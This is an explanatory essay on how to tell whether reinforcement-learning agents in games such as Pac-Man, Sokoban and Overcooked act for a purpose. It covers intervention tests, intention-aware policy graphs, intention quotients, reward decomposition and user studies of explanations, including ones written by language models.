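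If a purpose requires a represented goal, this evidence supports "it went round the wall in order to push the box onto the target" much more strongly than any pattern of behaviour could, because something in the agent represents the route to the target, and changing that representation changes what the agent does. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples in which the network appeared to drop a bad route. The experiment also didn't include outcome devaluation, so it doesn't show whether the agent would change its plan if a target lost its value.

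Bush and colleagues studied an agent that was well suited to planning, because its memory has the same layout as the board and Sokoban is hard to play without looking ahead. They found similar signs of planning in a more ordinary network without such a memory, but they say nobody knows whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic game. The finding doesn't apply to the Q-learners in the Berkeley assignment, because a table with one value per move can't store a plan.

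Bush and colleagues also trained an agent of the same design on Mini PacMan, a simplified version with pellets, power pills and chasing ghosts. It played in randomly generated mazes with varying numbers of ghosts. Unlike with the Sokoban agent, they at first found little evidence from the probes that this agent represented its route to the end of the game. The probes worked better when used to predict only which squares the agent would step off within the next 16 moves. The predicted routes were usually connected, and many led to a power pill or, while ghosts were edible, to a ghost.

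An agent that plans a path to an edible ghost seems to distinguish it from a dangerous one, even though the mazes change from game to game. But Bush and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary. Their probes were only moderately accurate, and they think this may be because the agent plans in terms of something that merely correlates with the squares it will visit. They didn't edit the agent's plans to see whether its moves would change. The probes tested for where the agent was going, so they don't show whether it turns away from a dangerous ghost because it has a representation of being caught.

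### Agents that know the game already

Agents built on language models may already have been told the rules. Pac-Man is famous, so a large language model's training text will have included descriptions of it. Before its first move, the model can probably state that ghosts are dangerous and that a power pellet makes them harmless for a while. Its moves may still not depend on that knowledge. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested, for example, sometimes went after a useless key. To find out whether such an agent can learn what a ghost is from playing, experimenters would need to use a game that its training text doesn't describe and leave the rules unstated. They could then change what the objects do, as with the stopped cars in Freeway, and see whether the agent's moves change to match.

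## When behaviour fits a purpose in some states and not in others

Most of those experiments compared ordinary games with altered ones, but an agent's behaviour can also fit a purpose in some states and not in others of the same unaltered game. A Pac-Man agent might head for the nearest pellet at nine out of ten junctions and turn away at the others. Whether we can still say that it goes for pellets depends on why it turns away.

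People make exceptions too. A woman who wants cake may decline a slice because she is on a diet, and we wouldn't conclude that she doesn't want it. But she might decline for other reasons, some of which would count against the claim that she likes cake. She may have eaten it at office parties only for the company, and today she is alone. She may have misheard the offer, or she may like only chocolate cake and have been offered carrot.

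### Four causes of an exception

The diet corresponds to a second purpose that outweighs the first, as when a ghost is next to the pellet. In the learner with weighted features, a nearby pellet might add 6 to the value of a move and a nearby ghost might subtract 20. A move towards both is then worth −14, so the agent goes elsewhere. The pellet still counts, because if every available move led towards a ghost, the agent would pick one that also led to a pellet. In the same way, the woman still wants the cake while she declines it, and she might accept a very small slice. The learner with a table stores only the −14. It makes the same choice, but nothing in it corresponds to still wanting the pellet after turning away.

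To check for a second purpose, an experimenter can remove the ghost and change nothing else. If the ghost was the reason, the agent will now take the pellet. Intermediate cases are also worth testing, because an observer can explain away any exception by inventing a rival purpose. An agent that really weighs pellets against danger should accept more danger when there are more pellets to gain, and it should switch at a definite level of risk, as the agent in the junction example did. A rival purpose invented to explain a single move gives no such predictions.

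The office parties correspond to a shortcut that an agent might learn. While Pac-Man clears a corridor, there are pellets ahead of him but none behind, so an agent could do well by learning to keep going forwards without learning to look for pellets. It would then fail to go towards the nearest pellet when that pellet was behind it. The experimenter can test this by putting pellets behind the agent and clearing the corridor ahead, which separates the cue, the agent's direction of travel, from the pellets, much as stopping the opponent's paddle did in Pong. If the agent keeps going forwards, it was not following the pellets.

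Mishearing the offer corresponds to an error or a random move. If the agent is still exploring, its move will vary when the experimenter repeats the same state many times. Once exploration is off, a poor estimate produces the same bad move every time. The experimenter may be able to detect it by changing something that should not matter, such as a pellet in the far corner of the maze, and seeing whether the agent's move changes too. More training in that state should also remove the error, but improvement after training is weaker evidence that the move was an error, because the training might have taught the agent a new purpose.

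An agent's behaviour can seem to fit a purpose only in some states because the observer's categories are too broad. "It avoids ghosts" fails whenever Pac-Man has eaten a power pellet and chases them, because the observer has grouped dangerous and edible ghosts together. An experimenter can test this by setting up the same board twice, changing only whether the ghost is edible. If the agent always flees from the dangerous ghost and always chases the edible one, the apparent exception came from the observer's grouping.

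*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how categories can mislead. An agent at a traffic light earns a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red. It always goes up on green, always goes left on yellow, and on red it picks any direction except up. Suppose the light is yellow half the time and green only 5 per cent of the time. An observer who distinguishes only "red" from "not red" will see the agent go up in one out of eleven states that are not red, so the agent will look very unreliable even though it always goes up on green.

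| Cause of the exception | Change to the game | Result that points to this cause | What becomes of "it goes for pellets" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another purpose outweighs this one | Remove the ghost and leave the rest | The agent takes the pellet | It stands, with a condition |
| Shortcut | Put pellets behind the agent and clear the way ahead | The agent keeps going forwards | It fails as a claim about what the agent follows |
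| Error or random move | Repeat the state, or change an irrelevant detail | The move varies | It stands but is less reliable |
| Wrong categories | Change only the feature that sets the exceptions apart | The agent responds consistently to each version | It fails as worded, and a narrower claim may replace it |

A shortcut weakens the attribution most, because it casts doubt on the purpose even in the states where it seemed to fit. The agent that keeps going forwards was not heading for pellets at the other nine junctions either. As in Pong, though, the habit may still have its purpose on the etiological account. A second purpose weakens the attribution least, since the agent still has the first purpose and the second explains why it sometimes doesn't act on it.

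The number of exceptions is therefore a poor guide to whether the purpose is real. Suppose that in the earlier example of 1,000 junctions, all 100 exceptions occur where a ghost is beside the pellet, and that the agent always turns away at such junctions. The observer can then replace the list of exceptions with a short condition, "unless a ghost is beside it", which makes the pattern clearer. If the exceptions are scattered, the observer has to keep the list. But a short condition doesn't prove that the purpose is real. "It goes for the pellet unless the pellet is behind it" is also short, and only the altered corridor shows that the pellets didn't affect what the agent did. Ten exceptions of that kind would be stronger evidence against the purpose than a hundred with a ghost beside the pellet.

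### Policy graphs and intention values

Someone who can only watch an agent can't carry out these tests but can still find out where the exceptions are. The method that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues propose, the intention-aware policy graph, requires no access to the agent's network or its reward. It has six steps:

1. Record the agent playing many games.
2. Group the states by a few descriptions that people understand, such as "a pellet is on the next square" or "a ghost is near". All boards that fit the same descriptions count as one state, $s$.
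3. Count how much of the time the agent spends in each grouped state, how often it takes each action there, and which state follows. These frequencies make up the policy graph, in which the grouped states are points and the transitions are arrows between them.
4. Propose a desire $d$, which consists of an action $a_d$ and the set of states $S_d$ in which taking that action would fulfil the desire. For eating a pellet, these are the states with a pellet on the next square, and the action is moving onto that square.
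5. For every grouped state, compute the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire. This is the intention value, $I_d(s)$.
6. Choose a commitment threshold $C$ between 0 and 1, and attribute the intention only in states where $I_d(s) \ge C$.

The "desire" in the fourth step is only the observer's guess about the agent. The later steps measure how well the guess fits. In symbols, the intention value is

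$$I_d(s) = \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}(s,d)} P(\tau)\; P(a_d \mid \text{last state of } \tau),$$

where $\mathcal{T}(s,d)$ contains every sequence of states and actions that leads from $s$ to a state in $S_d$ without fulfilling the desire on the way. The probability of a sequence, $P(\tau)$, is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Because sequences can loop, there may be infinitely many of them, so the program works backwards from $S_d$ and stops when the remaining contributions become negligible.

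Suppose that from a certain junction the agent moves next to a pellet 80 per cent of the time and close to a ghost 20 per cent of the time. When it is next to a pellet, it eats the pellet 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise a ghost catches it. When it is close to a ghost, it escapes to a square next to a pellet half the time, and otherwise the ghost catches it. The intention value at the junction is then

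$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.72 + 0.09 = 0.81.$$

These values can also help explain why the agent made a particular move. Moving next to the pellet raises the intention value from 0.81 to 0.9, so "in order to eat a pellet" is a candidate explanation of that move. Moving close to the ghost lowers it to 0.45, so that purpose doesn't explain the move. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues make an allowance for gambles, since someone can buy a lottery ticket in order to win money even though they will probably lose.

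The threshold $C$ is there because people tend to overestimate small probabilities. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) describe it as the scepticism of the person who wants the explanation. It affects two quantities. Interpretability is the share of time the agent spends in states with an attributed intention. Reliability is the probability that the agent fulfils an intention once the observer has attributed it. A low threshold lets the observer explain most of the agent's behaviour, but more of the explanations will be wrong.

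The 2025 version covers only desires to do or achieve something. Desires to prevent something are left for later work, so the method can assess "it went right to eat the pellet" but not yet "it turned left to avoid the ghost".

### Agents that no proposed desire explained

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried the method on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A cook has to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a dish and take it to the serving area, and only the last step earns points. They built each graph from 1,500 games and tested three desires: to put the first onion in an empty pot, to add an onion to a pot that already held some, and to serve soup. They set $C$ at 0.5.

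The best result came from a kitchen where a counter separates the cooks. The observer attributed an intention to one agent 77 per cent of the time, and the agent fulfilled it in 91 per cent of cases. In a cramped kitchen, one agent of each pair specialised in cooking and the other in serving. Both usually fulfilled their attributed intentions, but the observer attributed one to the servers only about 15 per cent of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the game.

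For some agents, the three desires explained nothing. In the divided kitchen, the cook on the other side of the counter could not reach the pots or the serving area, so it could never fulfil any of the desires. Its job was to pass onions and dishes across, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest adding desires to put these things on the counter. In a different kitchen, an agent trained to work with an imitation of human players was never in a position to fulfil any of the desires. The pair still scored about 102 points per game, but the partner did all the work, and the researchers concluded that the agent had not trained properly and was behaving at random. The measurements for these two agents look alike, but the observer had proposed the wrong desires for the first agent, while the second probably had no purpose.

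The researchers also followed one game in the divided kitchen, in which an agent's behaviour departed from the proposed desires three times. Early on, it was holding an onion and seemed about to use either of two pots, then put the onion in one. The intention to use the other pot went unfulfilled only because the agent fulfilled a competing one, although its choice between the pots seems to have been random.

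Later, the agent went about 80 steps without any attributed intention. Both pots were full of soup, so it needed a dish to do anything useful, but its partner kept passing onions instead. The agent had no opportunity to act on a purpose, so this case differs from the four causes above, in which it acted against one.

Near the end of the game, the agent stood next to the serving area with soup in its hands and an onion on the counter in front of it. Instead of serving the soup, it spent the remaining time alternating between trying to pick up the onion and turning to face another way. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that it had learned to keep the counter clear, because its partner can't pass dishes across a full one. This would be a shortcut, since a clear counter usually led to a reward in training. However, the agent had never been in this state before, so it may just have been acting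 erratically. The researchers did not test their explanation, but they could do so by putting the onion on a different part of the counter. An agent with a habit of clearing the counter should go there, while a confused agent would have no particular reason to.

### The threshold in a Pac-Man game

Suppose an observer has grouped the states of a Pac-Man game into three kinds and computed the intention values for eating a pellet. The numbers are invented.

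| Grouped state | Share of the time | Intention value |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor full of pellets | 30% | 0.90 |
| Ghost between the agent and the nearest pellet | 20% | 0.30 |
| Junction with pellets on one side | 50% | 0.69 |

With $C = 0.2$, the observer attributes the intention in every state, and the agent goes on to eat a pellet in

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.69 = 0.675,$$

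or 67.5 per cent of cases. With $C = 0.5$, the states with a ghost in the way drop out. The attribution then covers 80 per cent of the time and is right in $0.615 / 0.8$, or about 77 per cent, of cases. With $C = 0.7$ only the corridor is left, so the attribution covers 30 per cent of the time and is right 90 per cent of the time.

None of these thresholds is the correct one. Somebody who only wants a rough idea of what the agent is doing may accept being wrong a third of the time, but that is too often for somebody who has to rely on each prediction. A threshold can also make a small difference look large. The junctions fall short of 0.7 by only 0.01, yet leaving them out removes half of the game.

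Similarly, an agent in Overcooked that was holding a dish in front of a finished pot had an intention value for serving of 0.505, just enough to attribute that intention at $C = 0.5$. It gave up serving almost half the time, apparently because its partner was standing near the dishes and might serve the soup instead. If the partner picked up a dish, it could use it only to serve the soup, and it would not cook until it had done so. A slightly more sceptical observer would have attributed no intention to serve in that state, even though the agent's hesitation made some sense.

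### What a random walker would score

The main criticism of intention values is that they can be high for an agent with no purpose. In a corridor full of pellets, almost any move leads to one, so an agent that moved at random there might score 0.88, only slightly below the trained agent's 0.90. The sum behind the intention value also has no time limit, so an agent that wanders for 100 steps before eating a pellet gets the same credit as one that goes straight to it. Raising the threshold makes this worse, because at $C = 0.7$ the sceptical observer keeps only the corridor, where the agent's success is the weakest evidence of a purpose.

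The Overcooked experiments included an agent that moved at random, and it showed high reliability in the cramped kitchen. But it spent less than 0.1 per cent of its time in states where any intention was attributed to it, so the two figures together would not suggest that it was trying to cook. Serving soup takes a long series of correct steps that a random agent hardly ever completes. Pellets are much easier to get, so in Pac-Man a random agent could score well on both figures.

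Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, traces the problem to the definition of the intention value, which combines what the agent chooses with how the game responds. A high value may mean the agent is pursuing the desire, the desire is easy to fulfil, or both. She proposes comparing the value with the potential intention, the highest intention value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that desire. This is work in progress, and she reports no results yet.

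Her example is a self-driving car that is about to change lanes when another vehicle cuts in. The car brakes and stays in its lane. It had intended both to change lanes and to stay safe, and when the two conflicted, it put safety first. This is the same kind of case as the cake and the diet, and the potential intention helps to identify it. If changing lanes had become impossible, both the actual and the potential value would be low. If the car could still have changed lanes but didn't, only the actual value would be low, and something other than a lack of opportunity must have stopped it. That might have been a stronger purpose, a shortcut or an error, so the observer would still need the interventions.

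In the Pac-Man game, suppose the potential intention is 0.35 when a ghost is in the way. The agent's 0.30 then looks much better, because hardly anything more was possible. For the corridor, however, the comparison doesn't help. If the potential intention there is 0.98, the trained agent's 0.90 is close to the maximum, but so is the random walker's 0.88. The observer needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. With $R$ for the random walker's value and $PI$ for the potential intention, one can compute how far the agent has got from the first to the second:

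$$\frac{I - R}{PI - R}.$$

This has the same form as the measure of goal-directedness that compares an agent's return with what its capabilities allow.

| Grouped state | Random walker | Agent | Potential | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor full of pellets | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Ghost in the way | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Junction | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.6 |

The order of the three states is now reversed. The agent does the most for the sake of a pellet in the state where it is least likely to get one.

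The result for the corridor is also fragile, because the two limits are so close together that a small error in either changes it a lot. If the random walker's value were 0.86, the result would be 0.33 instead of 0.2. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, deal with this by measuring the distance between the limits separately. Their lower limit is the policy least likely to bring about the outcome, not a random policy as in the example above. They call the distance between the best and worst policies the scope of agency, and the agent's position between them the intention-quotient. If the scope is small, they conclude that there isn't enough evidence either way.

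Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, next to a parked truck that blocks the view. The car's intention-quotient for the collision was 0.73, just below their threshold of 0.75, but the scope was only 0.18, meaning that a collision was almost as likely whatever the car did. They then varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. Over 21 scenarios, the average scope rose to 0.50, the minimum they had set, and the quotient rose to 0.84. They concluded that there was evidence that the car intended the collision. When they compared three driving policies, the quotients were 0.86, 0.53 and 0.14. After 100 scenarios, they still had no verdict on the policy that scored 0.53.

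The same approach could fill the gap that policy graphs leave in explaining ghost avoidance. If capture is the outcome, an agent that avoids it well will have a quotient near 0. In an empty part of the maze, every policy avoids capture equally well, so the scope there is close to zero and the agent's survival is weak evidence that it aims to avoid ghosts.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues also describe a strict standard, under which an agent that knew everything about its world and intended a certain outcome would maximise the chance of that outcome in every state. A single lapse would then refute the claim that the agent intended it. They relax this standard because real agents have imperfect information. But an agent with two purposes would fail the strict test even if it knew everything, since it would sometimes sacrifice one for the other. They leave conflicting intentions for future work.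 They also note that their evidence is always incomplete, because it doesn't include the agent's beliefs.

Both limits are hard to obtain from recordings of a finished policy, because the recordings don't show where its other moves would have led. If the states are grouped finely enough, the best recorded move is the one the agent made, so the agent's potential intention equals its actual one. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs can't be used to reason about actions the agent never took. Finding the potential intention or the random baseline requires playing the other moves in the game or having an accurate model of it, as Cano Córdoba and colleagues had for their car.

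### A limited purpose or a summary of habits

Suppose these tests show that an agent goes for pellets only in the left half of the maze. It might have a purpose there, or "it goes for pellets on the left" might only summarise a set of habits, one for each junction. The restriction alone doesn't tell us which, because a purpose can be limited to some situations, as when someone wants cake at parties but never at breakfast.

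Tests for plasticity and persistence can show whether the agent has a purpose in the left half or only habits. An experimenter can block the agent's usual corridor there, or move the pellets to a new place on that side. If the agent runs into the barrier, or follows its old route past where the pellets used to be, it had only habits.

Intention values cannot show whether an agent has a purpose or only behaves as if it did, because the observer calculates them from a table of what the agent did in each state. The agent that replayed recorded moves in Ms. Pac-Man would score very high for eating pellets all along its route. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that some agents may have no explicit intentions, and that attributing intentions to them may not be strictly correct. They defend the practice as useful, so their method is better at finding the states in which a purpose predicts the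 agent's behaviour than at showing that the agent has one.

On the etiological account, a set of habits can have a purpose. If training preserved each habit because it led to pellets, they all have the same purpose, even if no single mechanism produces them. An agent with only these habits would still lack a way to reach a pellet when none of them applies, and the barrier in the corridor tests for this.

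## What this means for explanations given to people

Most people who watch a Pac-Man agent will explain its moves by purposes without running any of these tests. People do this even with simple shapes. In a 1944 study, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle with an opening in it, and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased and fought one another. Pac-Man has a mouth and four pursuers, so people are even more likely to describe it this way. The left turn's resemblance to an escape is therefore weak evidence that it is one.

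The psychologist Bertram Malle has studied what people accept as an explanation of someone's behaviour. When they think the behaviour was intentional, they expect the person's reasons, meaning what she wanted and believed, but for behaviour they think was unintentional, such as tripping, they accept an ordinary cause. Someone who asks why the agent turned left probably thinks the turn was intentional, so an answer about network weights won't seem to answer the question.

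People also like explanations by purpose when the agent is plainly a machine. In experiments that Balint Gyevnar and colleagues presented in 2025, some people explained what a self-driving car had done in various traffic scenarios, and others rated the explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation seemed to appeal to a purpose. But a high rating doesn't show that an explanation is true, or that it would help anyone predict what the car will do.

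### One move explained in four ways

At the junction in the earlier example, the agent can go left for one pellet or right for two, but if it goes right, a ghost catches it with probability 0.4. It goes left. The shortest explanation is the purpose, "it turned left to avoid the ghost", which leaves out how likely the ghost was to catch the agent and the extra pellet it gave up.

Reward components supply both. They split each Q-value into the parts that come from different kinds of reward, and researchers usually show these parts as coloured bars.

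| Component | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pellets | +10 | +20 | −10 |
| Steps | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Capture | 0 | −20 | +20 |
| Total | +8 | −2 | +10 |

The agent gave up 10 points in pellets to avoid an expected loss of 20 points from capture. An ordinary Q-learner can't provide this table, because it stores only the totals. Its designers have to make it learn a separate value for each kind of reward, as van Seijen and colleagues did. If the agent then chooses by the sum, the bars show the numbers it acts on. They don't show what it recognises on the screen, since an agent that judged danger from the displayed score, as the one in Amidar may have done, would also have a bar for capture.

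A contrastive explanation compares the agent's move with another it could have made. Here one could say that the agent went left instead of right because of the ghost, since going right would have been worth 18 without it. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) give an example from Ms. Pac-Man in *GANterfactual-RL*. The agent doesn't take the fastest path to a pill in the corner, and an onlooker can't tell whether it is avoiding a ghost or has failed to recognise the path. In an altered picture with no ghost, it takes the fastest path. This comparison is a small intervention, and it is much better evidence that the agent was avoiding the ghost than the original move alone.

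However, a neural network generates these altered pictures, and they often fail to produce the intended action. For the three agents Huber and colleagues tested, they succeeded in only 59, 49 and 46 per cent of cases. The network also changed between 27 and 55 per cent of the colour values on the screen, mostly by tiny amounts, so even a successful picture doesn't prove that removing the ghost changed the agent's action. An experimenter who can remove the ghost within the game avoids both problems.

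Feature influence measures how much each thing the agent observes contributed to its choice. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, calculate it with a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. In their example, three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats in a parliament. Any two can pass a bill, so each gets a third of the credit, including the party with two seats. The method adds the parties one at a time, measures how much difference each makes when it joins, and averages this over every possible order.

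For the left turn, the "players" are the position of the ghost and the positions of the pellets. Suppose that someone who knew neither would expect the agent to go left with probability 0.5. Knowing only the ghost's position raises this to 0.9, knowing only the pellets' positions lowers it to 0.2, and knowing both makes it 1. The influences are then

$$\phi_{\text{ghost}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.9 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.2)\right] = 0.6,$$

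$$\phi_{\text{pellets}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.2 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.9)\right] = -0.1.$$

The influences of the ghost and the pellets together account for the whole rise from 0.5 to 1. The ghost made the agent more likely to go left, and the pellets made it slightly less likely. These influences identify what affected the move but not its purpose, since an agent that went left to chase an edible ghost could have exactly the same ones.

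Beechey and colleagues also distinguish a feature's influence on the agent's action from its influence on the reward that follows and on the agent's prediction of that reward. This matters for the agent that replays a recording, because a ghost placed in its path would greatly affect its score without changing its moves.

### What people learned from them

The first sizeable experiments tested whether people could form an accurate picture of an agent from such displays. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues recruited 124 people with no background in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it made 14 choices about what to attack. Some saw only the game, while others also saw reward bars, saliency maps or both. Only the people who saw both gave significantly better descriptions of how the agent made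 its decisions than those who saw just the game.

The bars did help eight people notice a fault that nobody found without them. The agent never attacked its own side if it had a choice, yet even when it was attacking an enemy, it predicted unrealistically heavy losses from attacking friends. During training its random moves had sometimes hit friends, and it had learned to predict more such moves.

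Being able to describe the agent did not make people good at predicting its actions. Before each decision they had to guess what it would attack, and no group improved as the session went on. At one point, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friend, and 77 per cent of people guessed wrong. Some of them had expected it to deal with the greatest threat to its allies, a purpose they had supplied themselves. More information sometimes made predictions worse. On three decisions, the people who had seen everything did worst and those who had seen only the game did best.

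In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different weights on normal pellets, power pellets, edible ghosts and death. For each pair of these rewards, 159 people judged which one the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent. They saw five situations per agent, either as short videos or as still pictures with reward bars for the chosen move. People who saw the bars judged significantly better, but they were no more satisfied with their explanations than people who watched videos of decisive moments.

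One agent slightly preferred edible ghosts to normal pellets. Among people who saw randomly chosen moments, 12 per cent recognised this from videos and 20 per cent from reward bars. Among those who saw decisive moments, about 30 per cent recognised it from either format, which is no better than guessing among the three answers. People can therefore easily miss a weak preference, although reward bars help them see a strong one.

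Huber and colleagues tested their altered pictures on 81 people, who had to pick out the object that mattered most to each of three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The average score was 0.8 out of 3 without the altered pictures and 1.65 with them. People learned something from the pictures even though about half of such pictures don't make the agent take the action printed above them. But the pictures did not help people choose the agent that would survive longer or score more, or make them more satisfied.

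Huber and colleagues compare their result with two similar studies and report that people got 37 per cent of the maximum score with saliency maps, 50 per cent with altered pictures and 60 per cent with reward bars. Their own average of 1.65 out of 3 is actually 55 per cent. The ranking is only rough because the questions and participants differed between studies.

In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) tested whether people could identify an agent's purpose from an explanation of its behaviour. They trained one agent in a small Pac-Man game to eat food and another to hunt the ghost, with no reward for anything else. Users saw either positions that the agent tended to head for on its way elsewhere, or rules that grouped positions by the action the agent took there. They then chose between "hunt", "eat" and "unclear". In the 32 responses the researchers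 kept, users were significantly more accurate with the intermediate positions. They marked fewer than 5 per cent of those explanations as unclear, compared with more than 25 per cent of the rules. This suggests that people recognise a purpose more easily from where an agent is heading than from what it does in each position. But users had only two purposes to choose from, and one was always right, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed an agent that had neither purpose.

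### Purposes written by language models

In these experiments, people had to work out the purpose for themselves. A large language model can now write it for them. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, describe a method that needs only a record of what the agent did:

1. Train a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state, to imitate the agent's moves.
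2. For the move in question, list the questions that the tree asked and the answers that led it to choose that move.
3. Give this list to a language model, with a description of the game, and ask it to explain the move.

For comparison, they also gave the model either a sample of the agent's recorded moves instead of the list, or no information about the agent's behaviour. To score the explanations, they needed agents whose goals they knew, so they wrote simple programs to play each game rather than training agents.

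Zhang and colleagues measured error rates in GPT-4's explanations of how agents acted in a rescue game. In the game, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims in a grid of 20 rooms. Some agents dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, while others explored every room first. An expert checked 20 explanations for each kind of situation. The table gives the share that failed to identify the agent's goal, including which room it was heading for.

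| Agent and situation | With the tree's questions | With recorded moves | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues first, goal more than a step away | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Rescues first, goal one step away | 0% | 25% | 5% |
| Rescues first, move fits both strategies | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| Explores first, goal more than a step away | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| Explores first, goal one step away | 30% | 5% | 10% |
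| Explores first, move fits both strategies | 65% | 100% | 100% |

The tree's questions usually helped, but the error rates for exploring agents remained high. Many of those errors were about the room. When an exploring agent's goal was more than a step away, GPT-4 correctly recognised in 90 per cent of cases that the agent was exploring, but named the right goal in only 25 per cent.

The last row shows the more serious problem. When a move fitted both strategies, GPT-4 described the agent as rescuing people unless the tree's questions indicated otherwise. Its prompt described a rescue game, and it gave the purpose a sensible rescuer would have. Zhang and colleagues also included an agent that ignored rubble and victims and followed a fixed route. Without the tree's questions, GPT-4 identified this behaviour in at most 5 per cent of cases and again tended to describe a rescuer. With the questions,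 it was right in 80 per cent of cases.

For Pac-Man, Zhang and colleagues report rankings instead of error rates. A second language model compared each set of explanations with the agent's true goal and picked the most accurate. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations, those written without any information about the agent's behaviour came first most often, in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for those based on the tree's questions. A likely reason is that GPT-4 could guess the goal, since Pac-Man is famous and the simple agent played it as anyone would expect. GPT-4 would presumably make the same guess about an agent replaying a recording, and for that agent "it turned left to avoid the ghost" would be wrong.

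Readers can't be relied on to catch such mistakes. Zhang and colleagues asked 29 students to predict the rescue agent's next move. The students were significantly more accurate with explanations based on the tree's questions than with explanations based on recorded moves or no explanation. But they couldn't tell which explanations contained invented facts, and they liked the explanations based on recorded moves about as much as the better ones. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation hadn't matched the agent's strategy but defended it because it could have been true of another agent.

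Explaining an action by its purpose can mislead people even when the explanation contains no invented facts, because they infer so much from it. If a friend says she turned left to avoid a dog, we can assume that she saw the dog, that she would have avoided it on another street too, and that she would have gone right if she had known it was friendly. For a Pac-Man agent, each of these assumptions needs separate evidence, but an explanation can sound just as natural without that evidence.

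### Testing explanations by what people can do with them

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, criticise researchers for relying on people's opinions of explanations. They propose testing whether an explanation helps people to do something that an observer can check:

- predict the agent's next action or next several actions
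- pick the agent's overall goal from a list
- predict its next sub-goal, such as crossing a particular bridge
- find a change to the situation that would make it act differently

A test of whether people understand an explanation must not ask for something the explanation already states. "It turned left to avoid the ghost" states both the action and the goal, so asking people to name either one tests only reading comprehension. A fair test would show them new boards and ask where the agent will go, or what would have to change for it to turn right. The test could also measure how long they take to answer.

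Asking people to pick the agent's goal from a list is a reasonable test of explanations that don't state the goal, such as reward bars. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) does this in a survey about four Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. Three of the goals are ones a human player might have, such as eating dots, and the fourth would seem irrational to people. Users see explanations of 20 game situations, five from each agent, as video, images or text. The irrational goal is a good precaution, because people who just assume that the agent plays sensibly will get that one wrong.

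The weakness of this test is that Gyevnar and Towers define the agent's goal as whatever its reward function rewards. Under this definition, a person who correctly saw that the CoinRun agent was heading for the end of the level would get no credit, because the reward was for the coin. Even without a shortcut, an agent's rewards can be a poor guide to its priorities. Septon and colleagues found that a Ms. Pac-Man agent with equal weights on all its rewards concentrated on normal pellets, which earned the least, because the maze contains so many of them. So they studied each agent's Q-values and moves over several full games before deciding which answers to count as correct.

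Asking people to predict the agent's next action avoids this problem, but they can guess right for the wrong reasons. Given a sample of the fixed-route agent's moves, GPT-4 predicted the next action 65 per cent of the time but never identified the reason for it. It had detected that the agent kept moving north and south. Tests must therefore use boards on which rival purposes, such as getting a pellet and avoiding a ghost, predict different moves.

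### What a player, a developer and a court need

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy. Which kind of explanation a person needs depends on their task.

Someone playing alongside the agent has to predict its next few moves quickly, so the most useful explanation for her is probably a broad purpose with its main exception, such as "it runs from ghosts unless it has just eaten a power pellet". She doesn't need to know the mechanism, and Anderson's results suggest that too much detail would slow her down. The commitment threshold expresses how often the purpose may fail before she should stop relying on it, which depends on how bad a wrong guess would be for her.

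A developer looking for a fault most needs to know about the exceptions. A purpose can be worse than no explanation if it makes a faulty agent sound sensible. "It moved its paddle up to return the ball" would hide the Pong shortcut. Reward components and contrasts are more useful because they can show which estimate is wrong or which object the agent ignores. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes an online study designed around this task, with a cooking game and non-expert users. The study tests whether explanations help people recognise what in the agent's surroundings caused it to fail. It measures trust and satisfaction separately, which is sensible because satisfaction did not rise with accuracy in the Pac-Man studies.

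An investigator usually has to explain a single event after something has gone wrong. A statement that the agent avoids collisions 99 per cent of the time doesn't explain the one it had. She needs the exact version of the policy, a record of what it observed, and a simulator in which she can replay the event with one thing changed at a time. Even then, one scenario may not be enough. When Cano Córdoba and colleagues studied the simulated car that hit a pedestrian, they found evidence of intent only after they varied the conditions.

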